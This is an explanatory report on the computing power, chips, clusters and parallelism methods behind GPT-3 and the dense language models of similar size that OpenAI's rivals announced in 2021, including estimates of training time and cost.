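# Computing power and the labs that matched GPT-3 in 2021

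## What did it take to train GPT-3, and who followed in 2021?

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it and can write by doing this repeatedly. The American company OpenAI described it in May 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. No earlier dense model had more than about a tenth as many. A dense model uses all its parameters on every piece of text, while a sparse model uses only a small share at a time and so can have many more parameters without needing much more computation.

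Over the next year and a half, only a handful of developers, in the United States, Britain, Israel, South Korea and China, announced dense models of roughly GPT-3's size or larger. Why these developers did so and others did not matters for AI policy as well as for history. If the others lacked hardware, whoever controls the chips has a large say in who can build advanced systems. If they lacked knowledge, a leading developer might hold its rivals back by keeping its methods secret.

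### What OpenAI published and what it kept

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested whether a large enough model could manage without this step. They put a few worked examples into GPT-3's input without changing its parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples and 71.2% with a few, which beat models that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task.

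Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3 as OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2 with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each working with lists of 12,288 numbers (the model's width), and an outsider can use these dimensions to check the reported number of parameters. Four months earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had put the size of such a model at 12 × layers × width², leaving aside the table that turns words into numbers. For GPT-3 the formula gives 173.9 billion parameters. The table adds 0.6 billion, and the total of 174.6 billion matches the exact count in OpenAI's appendix.

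OpenAI described the training text in similar detail. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 60% of them came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI filtered from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, English Wikipedia, and two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, which the paper hardly describes.

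OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's training code or its weights, the parameter values that result from training. Customers could use the model only through an API, a service that sent their text to GPT-3 on machines OpenAI controlled. A rival therefore had a fairly complete published description of how to train such a model, but still had to write the software and pay for the training run itself.

### How much arithmetic

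Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the final training run, and it follows almost entirely from the size of the model and the amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues derive the rule like this. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because the computer has to work out two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate results. That makes four more operations, and six in all:

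training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3, this comes to 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues, using the unrounded parameter count, report 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The largest version of GPT-2 had needed tens of petaflop/s-days.

The rule is a good approximation for GPT-3. It leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, but by Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention adds only about 1.4% for a model shaped like GPT-3. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that researchers also disagree on whether to count the parameters in the word table, but for GPT-3 that choice changes the answer by less than half a percent.

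A bigger problem in comparing models is that papers don't all use the factor of 6. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), the paper on a model from the Chinese server maker Inspur, multiplies by 8 because the training software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass, which amounts to a second forward pass. The chips do have to perform these extra operations, but they add nothing to what the model learns. Using 8 rather than 6 makes the compute figure a third higher for the same model and training data.

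### From operations to machines

This work is done on chips called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 125 teraflop/s, or 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second. A single V100 running continuously at peak speed would take 80 years to train GPT-3.

*ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the paper on a model from the Chinese search company Baidu, describes a more practical arrangement. If 2,048 V100s each ran at half their peak speed, together they would perform 2,048 × 62.5 teraflop/s, or 1.28 × 10^17 operations per second. At that speed, the 3.14 × 10^23 operations needed to train GPT-3 would take 2.45 million seconds, or about 28 days.

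The assumption that chips run at half their peak speed matters a great deal. A training run's utilisation, the share of peak speed it achieves, is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper by outside researchers on the energy that AI training consumes, estimated that training GPT-3 would take 90 days on 310 GPUs, or about 28,000 GPU-days. The researchers knew only the total compute and assumed full speed on a slightly faster version of the V100. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) later reported a measured speed, supplied by OpenAI, of 24.6 teraflop/s per chip, roughly 20% of the peak. At that speed, training GPT-3 takes about 148,000 GPU-days, more than five times the outside estimate, and Baidu's 2,048 GPUs would need 72 days rather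 than the 28 that Sun and colleagues estimate.

This makes compute and know-how harder to separate than they seem, because a team that doubles its chip utilisation gains as much computing power as one that doubles its stock of chips.

Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 for the same paper, which together took about 515 petaflop/s-days of computing, or 14% as much as the main run. When they found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, they decided that training GPT-3 again would cost too much, even though OpenAI had better access to computing power than nearly anyone.

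### Why the chips have to work together

Training GPT-3 takes a lot of memory as well as time. Sun and colleagues put the storage needed at 2.1 terabytes, or 12 bytes per parameter. This covers the parameter itself and two running averages that the usual training method keeps for each one. A V100 holds 32 gigabytes, so it takes at least 66 of them just to store the model during training, and the developer has to split the model across them.

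There are three common ways to divide the work, and large runs combine them. Wu and colleagues explain each in some detail.

- **Tensor parallelism** splits every layer over several chips, usually within one server. Each chip does part of a multiplication, and then all of them exchange results. This happens four times per layer for each forward and backward pass, so a model with 96 layers requires 384 exchanges each time. The links between the chips have to be very fast.
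- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each server a block of consecutive layers. The first server passes its results to the second, and so on down the line. Servers at the far end stand idle until work reaches them. To shorten the wait, engineers cut each batch of text into small portions and feed them in one after another. With p stages and m portions, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the working time: 8 stages and 32 portions waste about 22%.
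- **Data parallelism** makes several copies of the whole arrangement and gives each copy different text. The copies then combine what they have learned, so that they all continue with the same parameters.

The total number of chips is the number that share each layer, multiplied by the number of pipeline stages and the number of copies of the model. Inspur, for example, split each layer over 8 GPUs, used 38 pipeline stages and ran 7 copies, for a total of 2,128 GPUs. OpenAI split GPT-3 both within and across layers, and chose the model's exact dimensions partly so that it would spread evenly over the GPUs.

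Because of all this traffic, a developer needs a cluster, meaning many accelerators on one fast network. (Google calls its TPU clusters pods.) Two thousand GPUs scattered over a hundred university departments have the same combined peak speed as two thousand in one cluster, but they could not have trained GPT-3 by these methods. Compute access therefore means being able to use a large enough cluster for long enough, whether the developer owns, rents or borrows it, or receives time on it as a grant.

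### The machine that Microsoft built

Brown and colleagues write in the GPT-3 paper that they trained all their models on V100s "on part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft", but they do not say how large a part or for how long. Many later accounts state that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 GPUs, a figure that does not appear in the paper's description of the hardware. Wu and colleagues cite the GPT-3 paper and an Nvidia blog post for it, while *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a survey of neural networks in astronomy, cites the GPT-3 paper alone.

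The number 10,000 fits an announcement Microsoft made at its developer conference in the same month. The company had built a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs in Azure, its cloud service, for OpenAI's exclusive use. The machine also had more than 285,000 CPU cores and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. Microsoft said it would have ranked among the five most powerful publicly known supercomputers. The company did not mention GPT-3 or the type of GPU in the announcement, and The Register's *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer* (2020) reports that Microsoft would not disclose the full specifications. A later timeline by Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, reproduced on the web page *Microsoft supercomputers*, identifies the chips as V100s.

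OpenAI very likely used this cluster, then, but may not have used all of it. Patterson and colleagues list 10,000 V100s and a training time of 14.8 days, but these figures probably aren't independent confirmation. A footnote lists the chips' speed and power draw, the total number of operations and the data centre's energy overhead as OpenAI's measurements, but not the number of chips. And dividing the total compute by the measured speed of 10,000 chips gives exactly 14.8 days. With 5,000 chips, the same calculation gives about 30 days.

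The 148,000 GPU-days figure is reliable because it does not depend on how many chips OpenAI used at once. The 10,000 figure is best read as the number of GPUs in the machine, and 14.8 days as the shortest time the run could have taken on it.

### The rivals of 2021

The table lists the dense models of roughly GPT-3's size that developers announced or published in 2021.

| Developer | Model | Parameters | Date |
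|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory (China) | PanGu-α | 200 billion | April 2021 |
| Naver (South Korea) | HyperCLOVA | 204 billion | May 2021 |
| Google (United States) | LaMDA | 137 billion | May 2021 |
| AI21 Labs (Israel) | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 178 billion | August 2021 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia (United States) | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | October 2021 |
| Inspur (China) | Yuan 1.0 | 245 billion | October 2021 |
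| DeepMind (Britain) | Gopher | 280 billion | December 2021 |
| Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory (China) | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 billion | December 2021 |

The field was moving so fast that Inspur presented Yuan 1.0 as the largest dense language model to date in the same month that Microsoft's *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* made the same claim for a model twice the size. Developers can also announce a model long after building it. DeepMind had produced Gopher by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but kept it private for a year. Parameter counts can mislead too, because a developer can train a very large model on relatively little text.

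The table includes no volunteer group and no university working alone. The most detailed study of the episode, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, attributes this mainly to access to compute, which it ranks as the biggest obstacle to developing models like GPT-3, followed by machine learning and engineering expertise. It makes an exception for Google and DeepMind, which already had the chips, engineers and data. According to the study, they hadn't appreciated how useful such a model would be or how predictably it would improve with size.

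Access to compute, more than know-how, may have determined which developers made the list. Know-how here means both algorithmic insight, such as the finding that larger models improve predictably, and the largely unwritten engineering skill of keeping a run going on thousands of chips. If so, every developer in the table should have had a cluster comparable to Baidu's 2,048 GPUs for weeks, and capable teams without one should be missing. A developer that had the chips and the published method but still failed or came late would be evidence against this explanation.

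## What machines did DeepMind, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and AI21 Labs use?

The 2,048 V100s in Baidu's estimate have a combined peak speed of 256 petaflop/s, or 2.56 × 10^17 operations per second. Peak speed is a better basis for comparing clusters than the number of chips, because some chips are much faster than others. The A100, Nvidia's successor to the V100, reaches 312 teraflop/s, two and a half times the V100's speed. Google's TPU v3 reaches 123 teraflop/s. The table applies these speeds to the four models from the United States, Britain and Israel.

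| Model | Chips | Combined peak speed | Length of run | Whose machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 4,096 TPU v3 | 504 petaflop/s | 38 days | Google's, a sister company |
| LaMDA (Google) | 1,024 TPU v3 | 126 petaflop/s | 58 days | Google's own |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | about 3,360 A100 (estimate) | 1,050 petaflop/s | about 35 days (estimate) | Nvidia's own |
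| Jurassic-1 Jumbo (AI21 Labs) | over 800 A100 | 250 petaflop/s | "many months" | Amazon's, rented |

Three of the four models used about as much hardware as the yardstick, or more. Google used only half as much for LaMDA, but trained it for two months.

### Gopher: four pods for 38 days

DeepMind is a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It trained Gopher on TPUs, the accelerators that Google designs for its own data centres and also rents out. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that the run took 920 hours in November and December 2020, in a Google data centre in Georgia. To finish by the end of December, DeepMind must have started by about 23 November, less than six months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper.

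Rae and colleagues give the number of chips, 4,096, only in a breakdown of the chips' time, but their carbon estimate confirms that DeepMind used that many throughout. If 4,096 chips draw 283 watts each for 920 hours, and data centre overhead adds 8%, the run consumes about 1,150 megawatt-hours. At the data centre's 0.33 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, that comes to 380 tonnes, the figure in the paper.

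Gopher was far too big for any one chip. During training, DeepMind stored each of its 280 billion parameters in 2 bytes, plus 4 bytes for each of the two running averages. At 10 bytes per parameter, that makes 2.8 trillion bytes, or 2.5 tebibytes (TiB). A tebibyte is slightly more than a terabyte and equals 1,024 gibibytes (GiB). A TPU v3 chip has two cores with 16 GiB of memory each, so the state of the training run alone would fill 160 cores, or 80 chips, leaving no room for the intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

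DeepMind combined three methods to make everything fit:

- It used tensor parallelism to split each layer over several cores.
- It partitioned the running averages. In plain data parallelism every copy of the model keeps a full set of them, which is wasteful because the sets are identical. DeepMind had each core keep only a share.
- It recomputed intermediate results in the backward pass, as Inspur did for Yuan 1.0, at a cost of 17% of the chips' time.

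Storing each of Gopher's parameters in only 2 bytes saved memory but interfered with training. The 2-byte format keeps so few digits that a small correction to a parameter often disappears in the rounding. DeepMind knew this and rounded up or down at random, so that small corrections would register on average. After Gopher was finished, tests on a model with 417 million parameters showed that random rounding did not fully solve the problem. Many of Gopher's parameters had gone through many training steps without changing at all. The solution was to keep an extra 4-byte copy of each parameter, partitioned like the running averages. For Gopher, this would have added about 1 TiB across 8,192 cores, or roughly an eighth of a gibibyte per core. DeepMind probably had enough memory for the extra copy but did not know during training that it was needed. It later published the finding.

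#### Why the pods mattered

A TPU v3 pod has up to 1,024 chips, and the direct links between them are fast enough for the constant exchanges that tensor and data parallelism require. Rae and colleagues measured the combined overhead of both at about 10% of Gopher's training time, and found that pipelining was unnecessary for any model that trained within one pod.

DeepMind trained Gopher on four pods. The network between pods is slower and more ordinary than the one within a pod. Pipelining suits this slower network because each pod only has to pass on the results from its last layer, which is little data. DeepMind therefore used tensor and data parallelism within each pod and pipelining between pods, after checking by simulation that this arrangement made sense for its hardware.

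DeepMind used four pods to save time. They did in 38 days what would have taken one pod between four and five months. A single pod, with 2,048 cores, would have had enough memory, since its 32 TiB was more than twelve times what the training state occupied. Using the extra pods left chips in the pipeline idle for 9% of the time in the later part of the run, and about twice that earlier. The idle time fell because DeepMind doubled the amount of text in each batch during training, from three to six million tokens, and larger batches keep a pipeline better filled.

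DeepMind may have shared the pods with other users, even during very large runs. Rae and colleagues mention that their compute totals leave out losses from "pre-emption", which happens when a scheduler stops one job to give its chips to a more urgent one. This is weak evidence of sharing, since the word appears in a general list of things they did not count. Either way, DeepMind did not build a cluster for Gopher or need to find an outside supplier.

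### LaMDA: one pod for two months

Google designed LaMDA for conversation, but first trained it as a general language model. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest version, with 137 billion parameters, took 57.7 days to train on 1,024 TPU v3 chips, which is one full pod. The paper describes no pipeline, which is consistent with DeepMind's finding that training within a pod doesn't need one.

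Google used two-dimensional sharding instead. Software treats the chips as a grid and splits the large tables of numbers in each layer along the grid's rows and columns, so that each chip holds one tile. Each batch contained only 256,000 tokens, or about 250 per chip, compared with six million per batch for Gopher. With so little text per chip, Google must have relied heavily on dividing up the layers themselves, which only works if the chips can exchange partial results very quickly.

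Thoppilan and colleagues report a utilisation of 56.5%, which was high for the time. Their carbon calculation multiplies 123 teraflop/s by 56.5%, so 123 is each chip's peak speed and the achieved speed was about 70, although one sentence in their paper reads as if each chip achieved 123. OpenAI got roughly 20% of peak speed from its V100s. Gopher's utilisation works out at about 30%, counting six operations per parameter and token and leaving out the recomputation.

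Some of Google's advantage may come from how it counted operations. If the 56.5% utilisation figure includes recomputed operations, the comparable figure is closer to 42%, which would still be the highest of the four. At this level of use, one pod nearly matched a much larger group of chips with lower utilisation. Google owned the pod, the data centre and the chip design.

### Megatron-Turing NLG: Nvidia's Selene

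Microsoft and Nvidia trained the largest of the 2021 models, with 530 billion parameters, on Selene, a supercomputer that Nvidia owned and also used for other work. Nvidia's Shoeybi mentions speed tests on up to 3,072 of Selene's GPUs in a note in the public code for Megatron, the company's software for training large language models.

Selene, as Microsoft and Nvidia describe it in their technical paper, had 560 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,480 GPUs. Each GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory. Very fast links connected the eight GPUs within a server. Each server also had eight network adapters, running at 200 gigabits per second each, that connected it to the rest of the machine through 850 switches, and two more adapters used only for storage. Selene's peak speed was 1.4 exaflop/s (1.4 × 10^18 operations per second), over five times the Baidu yardstick.

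This model needed a much longer pipeline than Gopher because of the way such a machine is laid out. Fast links connect 1,024 chips on TPUs, but Selene's fastest links connected only the eight GPUs within a server. The engineers therefore split each layer over the eight GPUs of one server and divided the model's 105 layers into 35 blocks of three, each on its own server. One complete copy of the model took 8 × 35 = 280 GPUs.

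They also used memory more freely than DeepMind. Their method takes 20 bytes per parameter: 6 for the parameter in a short and a long format, 6 for its gradient (the direction and size of the correction it needs) and 8 for the two running averages. The total is 10.6 terabytes. Holding this much would have taken at least 133 GPUs, and the 280 GPUs in each copy had 22.4 terabytes in total.

The remaining space had to hold intermediate results. A full batch of 1,920 text sequences would have produced 16.9 terabytes of these, even when the software kept only the results at the boundaries between layers. Feeding in one sequence at a time cut this to 8.8 gigabytes. The outcome was the same because the software can add up the corrections from all 1,920 sequences before applying them.

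#### How many of the GPUs, and for how long?

The technical paper gives speeds for three set-ups:

| Servers | GPUs | Copies of the model | Seconds per batch | Speed per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 2,240 | 8 | 60.1 | 126 teraflop/s |
| 350 | 2,800 | 10 | 50.2 | 121 teraflop/s |
| 420 | 3,360 | 12 | 44.4 | 113 teraflop/s |

Increasing the number of GPUs by 50%, from 2,240 to 3,360, made training only 35% faster. Idle time in the pipeline accounts for a little over half of the shortfall. With 8 copies of the model, each copy receives 240 of the 1,920 sequences in a batch, and its 35 pipeline stages are idle 12% of the time. With 12 copies, each receives 160 sequences, and the idle share rises to 18%. A developer can't keep enlarging the batch to keep more GPUs busy, because batches that are too large make the model worse. Each additional GPU therefore adds less speed, even for the owner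 of a 4,480-GPU machine.

The speeds in the table include recomputed operations. The first set-up achieves 93 teraflop/s per GPU if we count six operations per parameter per token, and 124 if we count eight to include recomputation. The second figure is very close to the reported 126. Excluding recomputed operations, Selene's GPUs ran at between 27% and 30% of their peak, about the same as Gopher's TPUs.

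Microsoft and Nvidia trained the model on 270 billion tokens. A full batch holds 1,920 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 3.9 million tokens, so the training data would fill about 68,700 full batches. At the three measured speeds, these would take 48, 40 and 35 days. The real run must have taken somewhat longer because the engineers began with much smaller batches, and any breakdowns would have added more time.

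The largest of the three set-ups, with 420 servers, is the most likely. It is the only one that fits the abstract of a talk at the engineering conference @Scale, which describes training the model on "over 3,000 A100 GPUs". It would have left a quarter of Selene free for other users. The widely repeated figure of 4,480 GPUs is the total for all of Selene.

Press reports spread two smaller numbers. The headline of ZDNet's *Microsoft and Nvidia create 105-layer, 530 billion parameter language model* adds that the model "needs 280 A100 GPUs", which is the number for a single copy. Training on only 280 GPUs would have taken about a year. Other reports mention 560 GPUs, but 560 was the number of servers, each of which held several GPUs. Either number would suggest that the largest dense model of 2021 needed less hardware than Jurassic-1, a model a third of its size.

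#### Did Azure play a part?

According to some summaries, the two companies trained the model on both Selene and Azure NDv4, a type of A100 machine that Microsoft rents out. One example is the AI-generated summary at the top of Nvidia's copy of the launch announcement, but the announcement itself names only Selene.

The original wording suggests that training took place only on Selene. Microsoft writes in the announcement that training "is done" on Selene and that Azure's NDv4 machines use "a similar reference architecture", meaning much the same design. Selene and NDv4 also appear together in a passage on which modern clusters are powerful enough for models of this kind, which a hasty reader could mistake for a statement about where the training took place. All three published speed measurements also come from Selene.

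Azure later ran a model of this size, but only as a speed test that did not produce a trained model. In *Azure scales 530B parameter GPT-3 model with NVIDIA NeMo Megatron*, Affaticati describes timing individual training steps on up to 175 rented machines with eight A100s each. Going from 105 machines to 175 cut the time per step from 88 seconds to 56. The test showed that Microsoft's cloud could by then offer customers hardware that could run a 530-billion-parameter model, though 1,400 GPUs is far fewer than Nvidia had used.

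Microsoft trained its largest model on a partner's supercomputer. It contributed staff and software, in particular DeepSpeed, a free library for splitting training over many GPUs. DeepSpeed provided the pipeline and data parallelism, while Nvidia's Megatron split individual layers across GPUs.

### Jurassic-1: a startup with rented GPUs

AI21 Labs is the strongest evidence that a lab could follow OpenAI without owning a large cluster. The Tel Aviv company had no parent company with a data centre. When it announced Jurassic-1 in August 2021, it had about 40 employees and had raised $34.5 million, according to VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3*.

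Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) mention in a footnote to *Jurassic-1*, AI21 Labs' technical paper, that training took "over 800 GPUs over many months", but they name neither the chip nor the supplier. The company's chief executive, Yoav Shoham, told VentureBeat only that it had used "hundreds" of GPUs on a public cloud service.

Amazon supplied AI21's machines. Watanabe (2023), *生成系 AI の学習向け Amazon EC2 の選択肢*, a Japanese-language presentation by an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, gives AI21 as an example of a customer using the P4d. Each P4d server has eight A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory each, half as much as those in Selene. PyTorch, the organisation behind the machine-learning software, lists a case study whose title also names P4d machines as the hardware for the 178-billion-parameter model. Eight hundred GPUs make up 100 of these servers, with a combined peak speed of 250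 petaflop/s, almost exactly the same as Baidu's 2,048 older V100s.

The rented servers had slower connections than Nvidia's own. Each P4d had 400 gigabits per second of network capacity, the same as the GPU servers in OpenAI's cluster but a quarter of what a server in Selene had for training traffic. But Amazon had designed the network for jobs spread over many machines.

AI21 combined all three kinds of parallelism and partitioned the running averages, as DeepMind had. It built its software on DeepSpeed and Megatron, which were also used to train Megatron-Turing NLG. This meant a small company could start from code that two of the largest firms in the industry had written and released for free.

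The hardware influenced the shape of AI21's model. A theory of how deep such networks should be suggested about 80 layers for a model of this size, compared with 96 in GPT-3. AI21 chose 76 because the layers had to divide into pipeline stages with equal amounts of work, and the parts within each layer had to divide evenly among the GPUs sharing it.

Lieber and colleagues used free software, but they report that numerical overflows, hardware failures and parts of the network that stopped contributing required solutions beyond what the packages offered.

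#### What it may have cost

Amazon's list price for a P4d was $32.77 an hour, so 100 of them cost about $79,000 a day, or $2.4 million a month. The total depends on how long "many months" was. Two benchmarks suggest roughly how long the training should have taken.

Watanabe cites an estimate that 1,024 A100s would take 34 days to train a model of GPT-3's size on 300 billion tokens, the amount AI21 used. With 800 GPUs, it would take 44 days. The estimate assumes GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it probably overstates how fast AI21's hardware was. Engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, tested a 175-billion-parameter model on 120 P4d servers and expected that 240 servers could train it in 25 days. With 100 servers, it would take 60 days.

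| Case, with 100 P4d servers | Days | Cost at list price | Share of the $34.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate cited by Watanabe | 44 | $3.4 million | 10% |
| AWS estimate | 60 | $4.7 million | 14% |
| Six months of continuous use | 183 | $14.4 million | 42% |

Both estimates are for a single run in which nothing goes wrong. AI21's "many months" probably included failed starts and restarts, and perhaps the smaller version of Jurassic-1. The six-month case is only an illustration, and a customer of this size would normally negotiate a discount. But even at half the list price, six months of computing alone would have cost a fifth of all the money the company had ever raised.

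A developer without its own cluster could therefore join the labs that matched GPT-3 in 2021 if a cloud company would rent it a hundred well-connected servers for months and its investors would let it spend millions of dollars on one model. AI21's access to compute depended on money, and the amount it needed was within reach of venture capital but beyond an ordinary university research grant.

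## What machines did the Korean and Chinese developers use?

AI21 Labs paid a cloud company for computing power. Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, installed its own supercomputer, and two of the three Chinese models of 2021 ran at least partly on a state-backed machine. The table uses 256 teraflop/s as the peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 910 chip, about twice that of a V100 and four-fifths that of an A100.

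| Model | Chips | Combined peak speed | Length of run | Whose machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA (Naver) | 1,024 to 1,120 A100 | 320 to 349 petaflop/s | "months" | Naver's own |
| PanGu-α (Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory) | 2,048 Ascend 910, later 1,024 | 524 petaflop/s, later 262 | under five months (inferred) | Peng Cheng Laboratory's, state-backed |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan (Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory) | 1,920 Ascend 910, plus V100s | 492 petaflop/s for the Ascends | unfinished at publication | Peng Cheng Laboratory's and Baidu's own |
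| Yuan 1.0 (Inspur) | 2,128 GPUs, type not stated | 266 petaflop/s if V100, 664 if A100 | 34 or 14 days (estimate) | probably Inspur's own |

The four developers each had hardware with a peak speed at least equal to that of the 2,048 V100s in Baidu's estimate. There is much less evidence about how long they used it than for Gopher or LaMDA.

### HyperCLOVA: a supercomputer from a catalogue

On 8 October 2020, a little over four months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, Naver announced that it was building a supercomputer with a speed of more than 700 petaflop/s. Lee reports in *Naver Builds Supercomputer... Strengthening AI Technology Competitiveness* that the company said it would use the machine to develop very large language models in Korean and Japanese that would surpass GPT-3.

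The machine went into operation that month. On 6 May 2021, seven months after announcing the hardware, Naver began using HyperCLOVA to correct typing errors and suggest search terms in its search engine. It unveiled the model on 25 May.

Naver operated the "in-house" supercomputer, but Nvidia had designed it. Naver identified the machine in a 2022 announcement as a DGX SuperPOD, a standard Nvidia product that consists of servers with eight A100s each and a tested plan for connecting them. A buyer needs money, electricity and space, but doesn't need to know how to design a cluster.

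Naver's Nako Sung told VentureBeat that the cluster had 140 of these servers, which makes 1,120 A100 GPUs. The advertised 700 petaflop/s comes from Nvidia's rating of 5 petaflop/s per server, which counts a feature that doubles the chip's speed by skipping zeros when half the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern. Training a dense model doesn't normally benefit from this feature. Without it, the machine's peak is 349 petaflop/s, still over a third more than the Baidu yardstick.

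Naver's technical paper, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021), gives a slightly smaller figure of 128 servers and 1,024 GPUs. The other 12 servers may have been spares or had other jobs.

The paper covers versions of HyperCLOVA with up to 82 billion parameters and does not describe the training of the 204-billion-parameter model. The 82-billion-parameter version took 13.4 days to train on 150 billion tokens. If all 1,024 GPUs worked on it, each achieved about 62 teraflop/s, or 20% of its peak. OpenAI got roughly the same utilisation from its V100s. At the same speed, the largest model would have needed 33 days for 150 billion tokens and 67 days for 300 billion. Sung said only that training took months, which fits the longer estimate.

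Naver also used existing training software, Nvidia's Megatron, and copied GPT-3's architecture. Kim and colleagues don't report how they split the largest model, but they must have spread it over several servers. At 12 bytes per parameter, the training state takes 2.4 terabytes, while the eight A100s in a server hold 320 or 640 gigabytes, depending on the version.

Most of the project's new work concerned the Korean language. Naver collected 561 billion tokens of text, largely from its own blogs, forums and question-and-answer site. It also changed how the model divides text into tokens, because Korean attaches particles and endings to words.

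Naver had a longer-term reason to own its machine, though a developer that wanted only one model could have rented one, as AI21 did. Kang reports in *Naver Takes a Step Closer to Securing AI Sovereignty* that the company feared its services would come to depend on foreign firms if it did not research essential AI technology itself. By September 2021, Naver was using the same supercomputer to develop the Japanese model.

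### PanGu-α: Huawei's chips in a state-backed machine

PanGu-α is the only model on the 2021 list trained entirely on Chinese-designed accelerators. It used Huawei's Ascend 910, a data-centre chip with 32 cores. Each core has 4,096 units, and each unit can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum in every clock cycle, which counts as two operations. At a billion cycles per second, the chip can perform 32 × 4,096 × 2 × 10^9, or about 2.6 × 10^14, operations per second, close to Huawei's official figure of 256 teraflop/s.

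TechInsights, a firm that analyses semiconductors, judged Huawei's Ascend chip impressive for a first attempt. Its peak speed is within 20% of the A100's, and it has 32 gigabytes of memory, as much as the V100s in Baidu's estimate. But peak speed overstates its advantage over the V100. In Huawei's own tests, a single Ascend was 9% faster than a V100 at learning to classify images and about 25% faster on BERT, a small language model. A cluster of 512 Ascends beat a similar V100 cluster by 32%.

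If the Ascend kept these leads over the V100 on very large models, PanGu-α's 2,048 Ascends were equivalent to between 2,200 and 2,700 V100s, rather than the 4,200 estimated from peak speeds. They would still have met the yardstick.

#### Cloud Brain II

The chips were in Peng Cheng Cloud Brain II, a cluster at Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen. According to Peng Cheng Laboratory's *PanGu-α Introduction*, the whole training run took place there. The laboratory led the project, and the other main members were two Huawei teams and Peking University.

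The complete machine had twice as many chips as PanGu-α used. *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, a presentation by Gao, the laboratory's director, lists 4,096 Ascend 910s and 2,048 ordinary processors, with a combined speed of about 10^18 operations per second. To suit this kind of work, the engineers gave each server four ordinary processors instead of the standard two, and two data links of 100 gigabits per second instead of two of 25. They also doubled the capacity of the network's upper levels relative to the servers' demand, so that all 512 servers could exchange data at full speed.

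Gao presents Cloud Brain II as public infrastructure. In his slides, he links it to the major science facilities that China's national planning commission included in the 14th Five-Year Plan, and to the needs of AI research and industry in Shenzhen and the surrounding region. The laboratory said it aimed to provide the AI community with computing power, data and models. It ran the later rounds of a national AI competition on the machine, and set aside more than 80 petaflop/s, about 8% of the total, for a software contest with over 5,000 participants.

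This access to compute differed from AI21's. A developer that worked with the laboratory could use thousands of chips without building a data centre or raising millions of dollars to rent one, but someone at the laboratory had to decide whose projects deserved the computing time.

#### Five techniques on 2,048 chips

*PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes "five-dimensional" parallelism, which combines the same five techniques that DeepMind used for Gopher, under partly different names. Tensor parallelism split the main tables of numbers in each layer into eight slices, one for each chip in a server. Pipeline parallelism divided the model's 64 layers into 16 blocks of four, and data parallelism ran 16 copies of the model. The developers also partitioned the running averages and recomputed intermediate results.

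Multiplying the 8 slices, 16 blocks and 16 copies gives 2,048, the total number of chips. Each copy of the model therefore used 128 chips, with about 4.1 terabytes of combined memory. The parameters alone took up about 750 gigabytes, and the whole training state took up several times more.

Like DeepMind, the developers matched each way of dividing the work to a level of the network. They used the fast links inside each server for tensor parallelism and the slower links between servers in the same rack for the pipeline.

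The slowest links, between racks, carried the traffic for data parallelism. The copies of the model have to combine their corrections, but they can send the corrections for the last layers while still calculating those for the earlier ones. Much of the communication therefore overlaps with the arithmetic, so a slow link delays training less here than it would between chips that share a layer.

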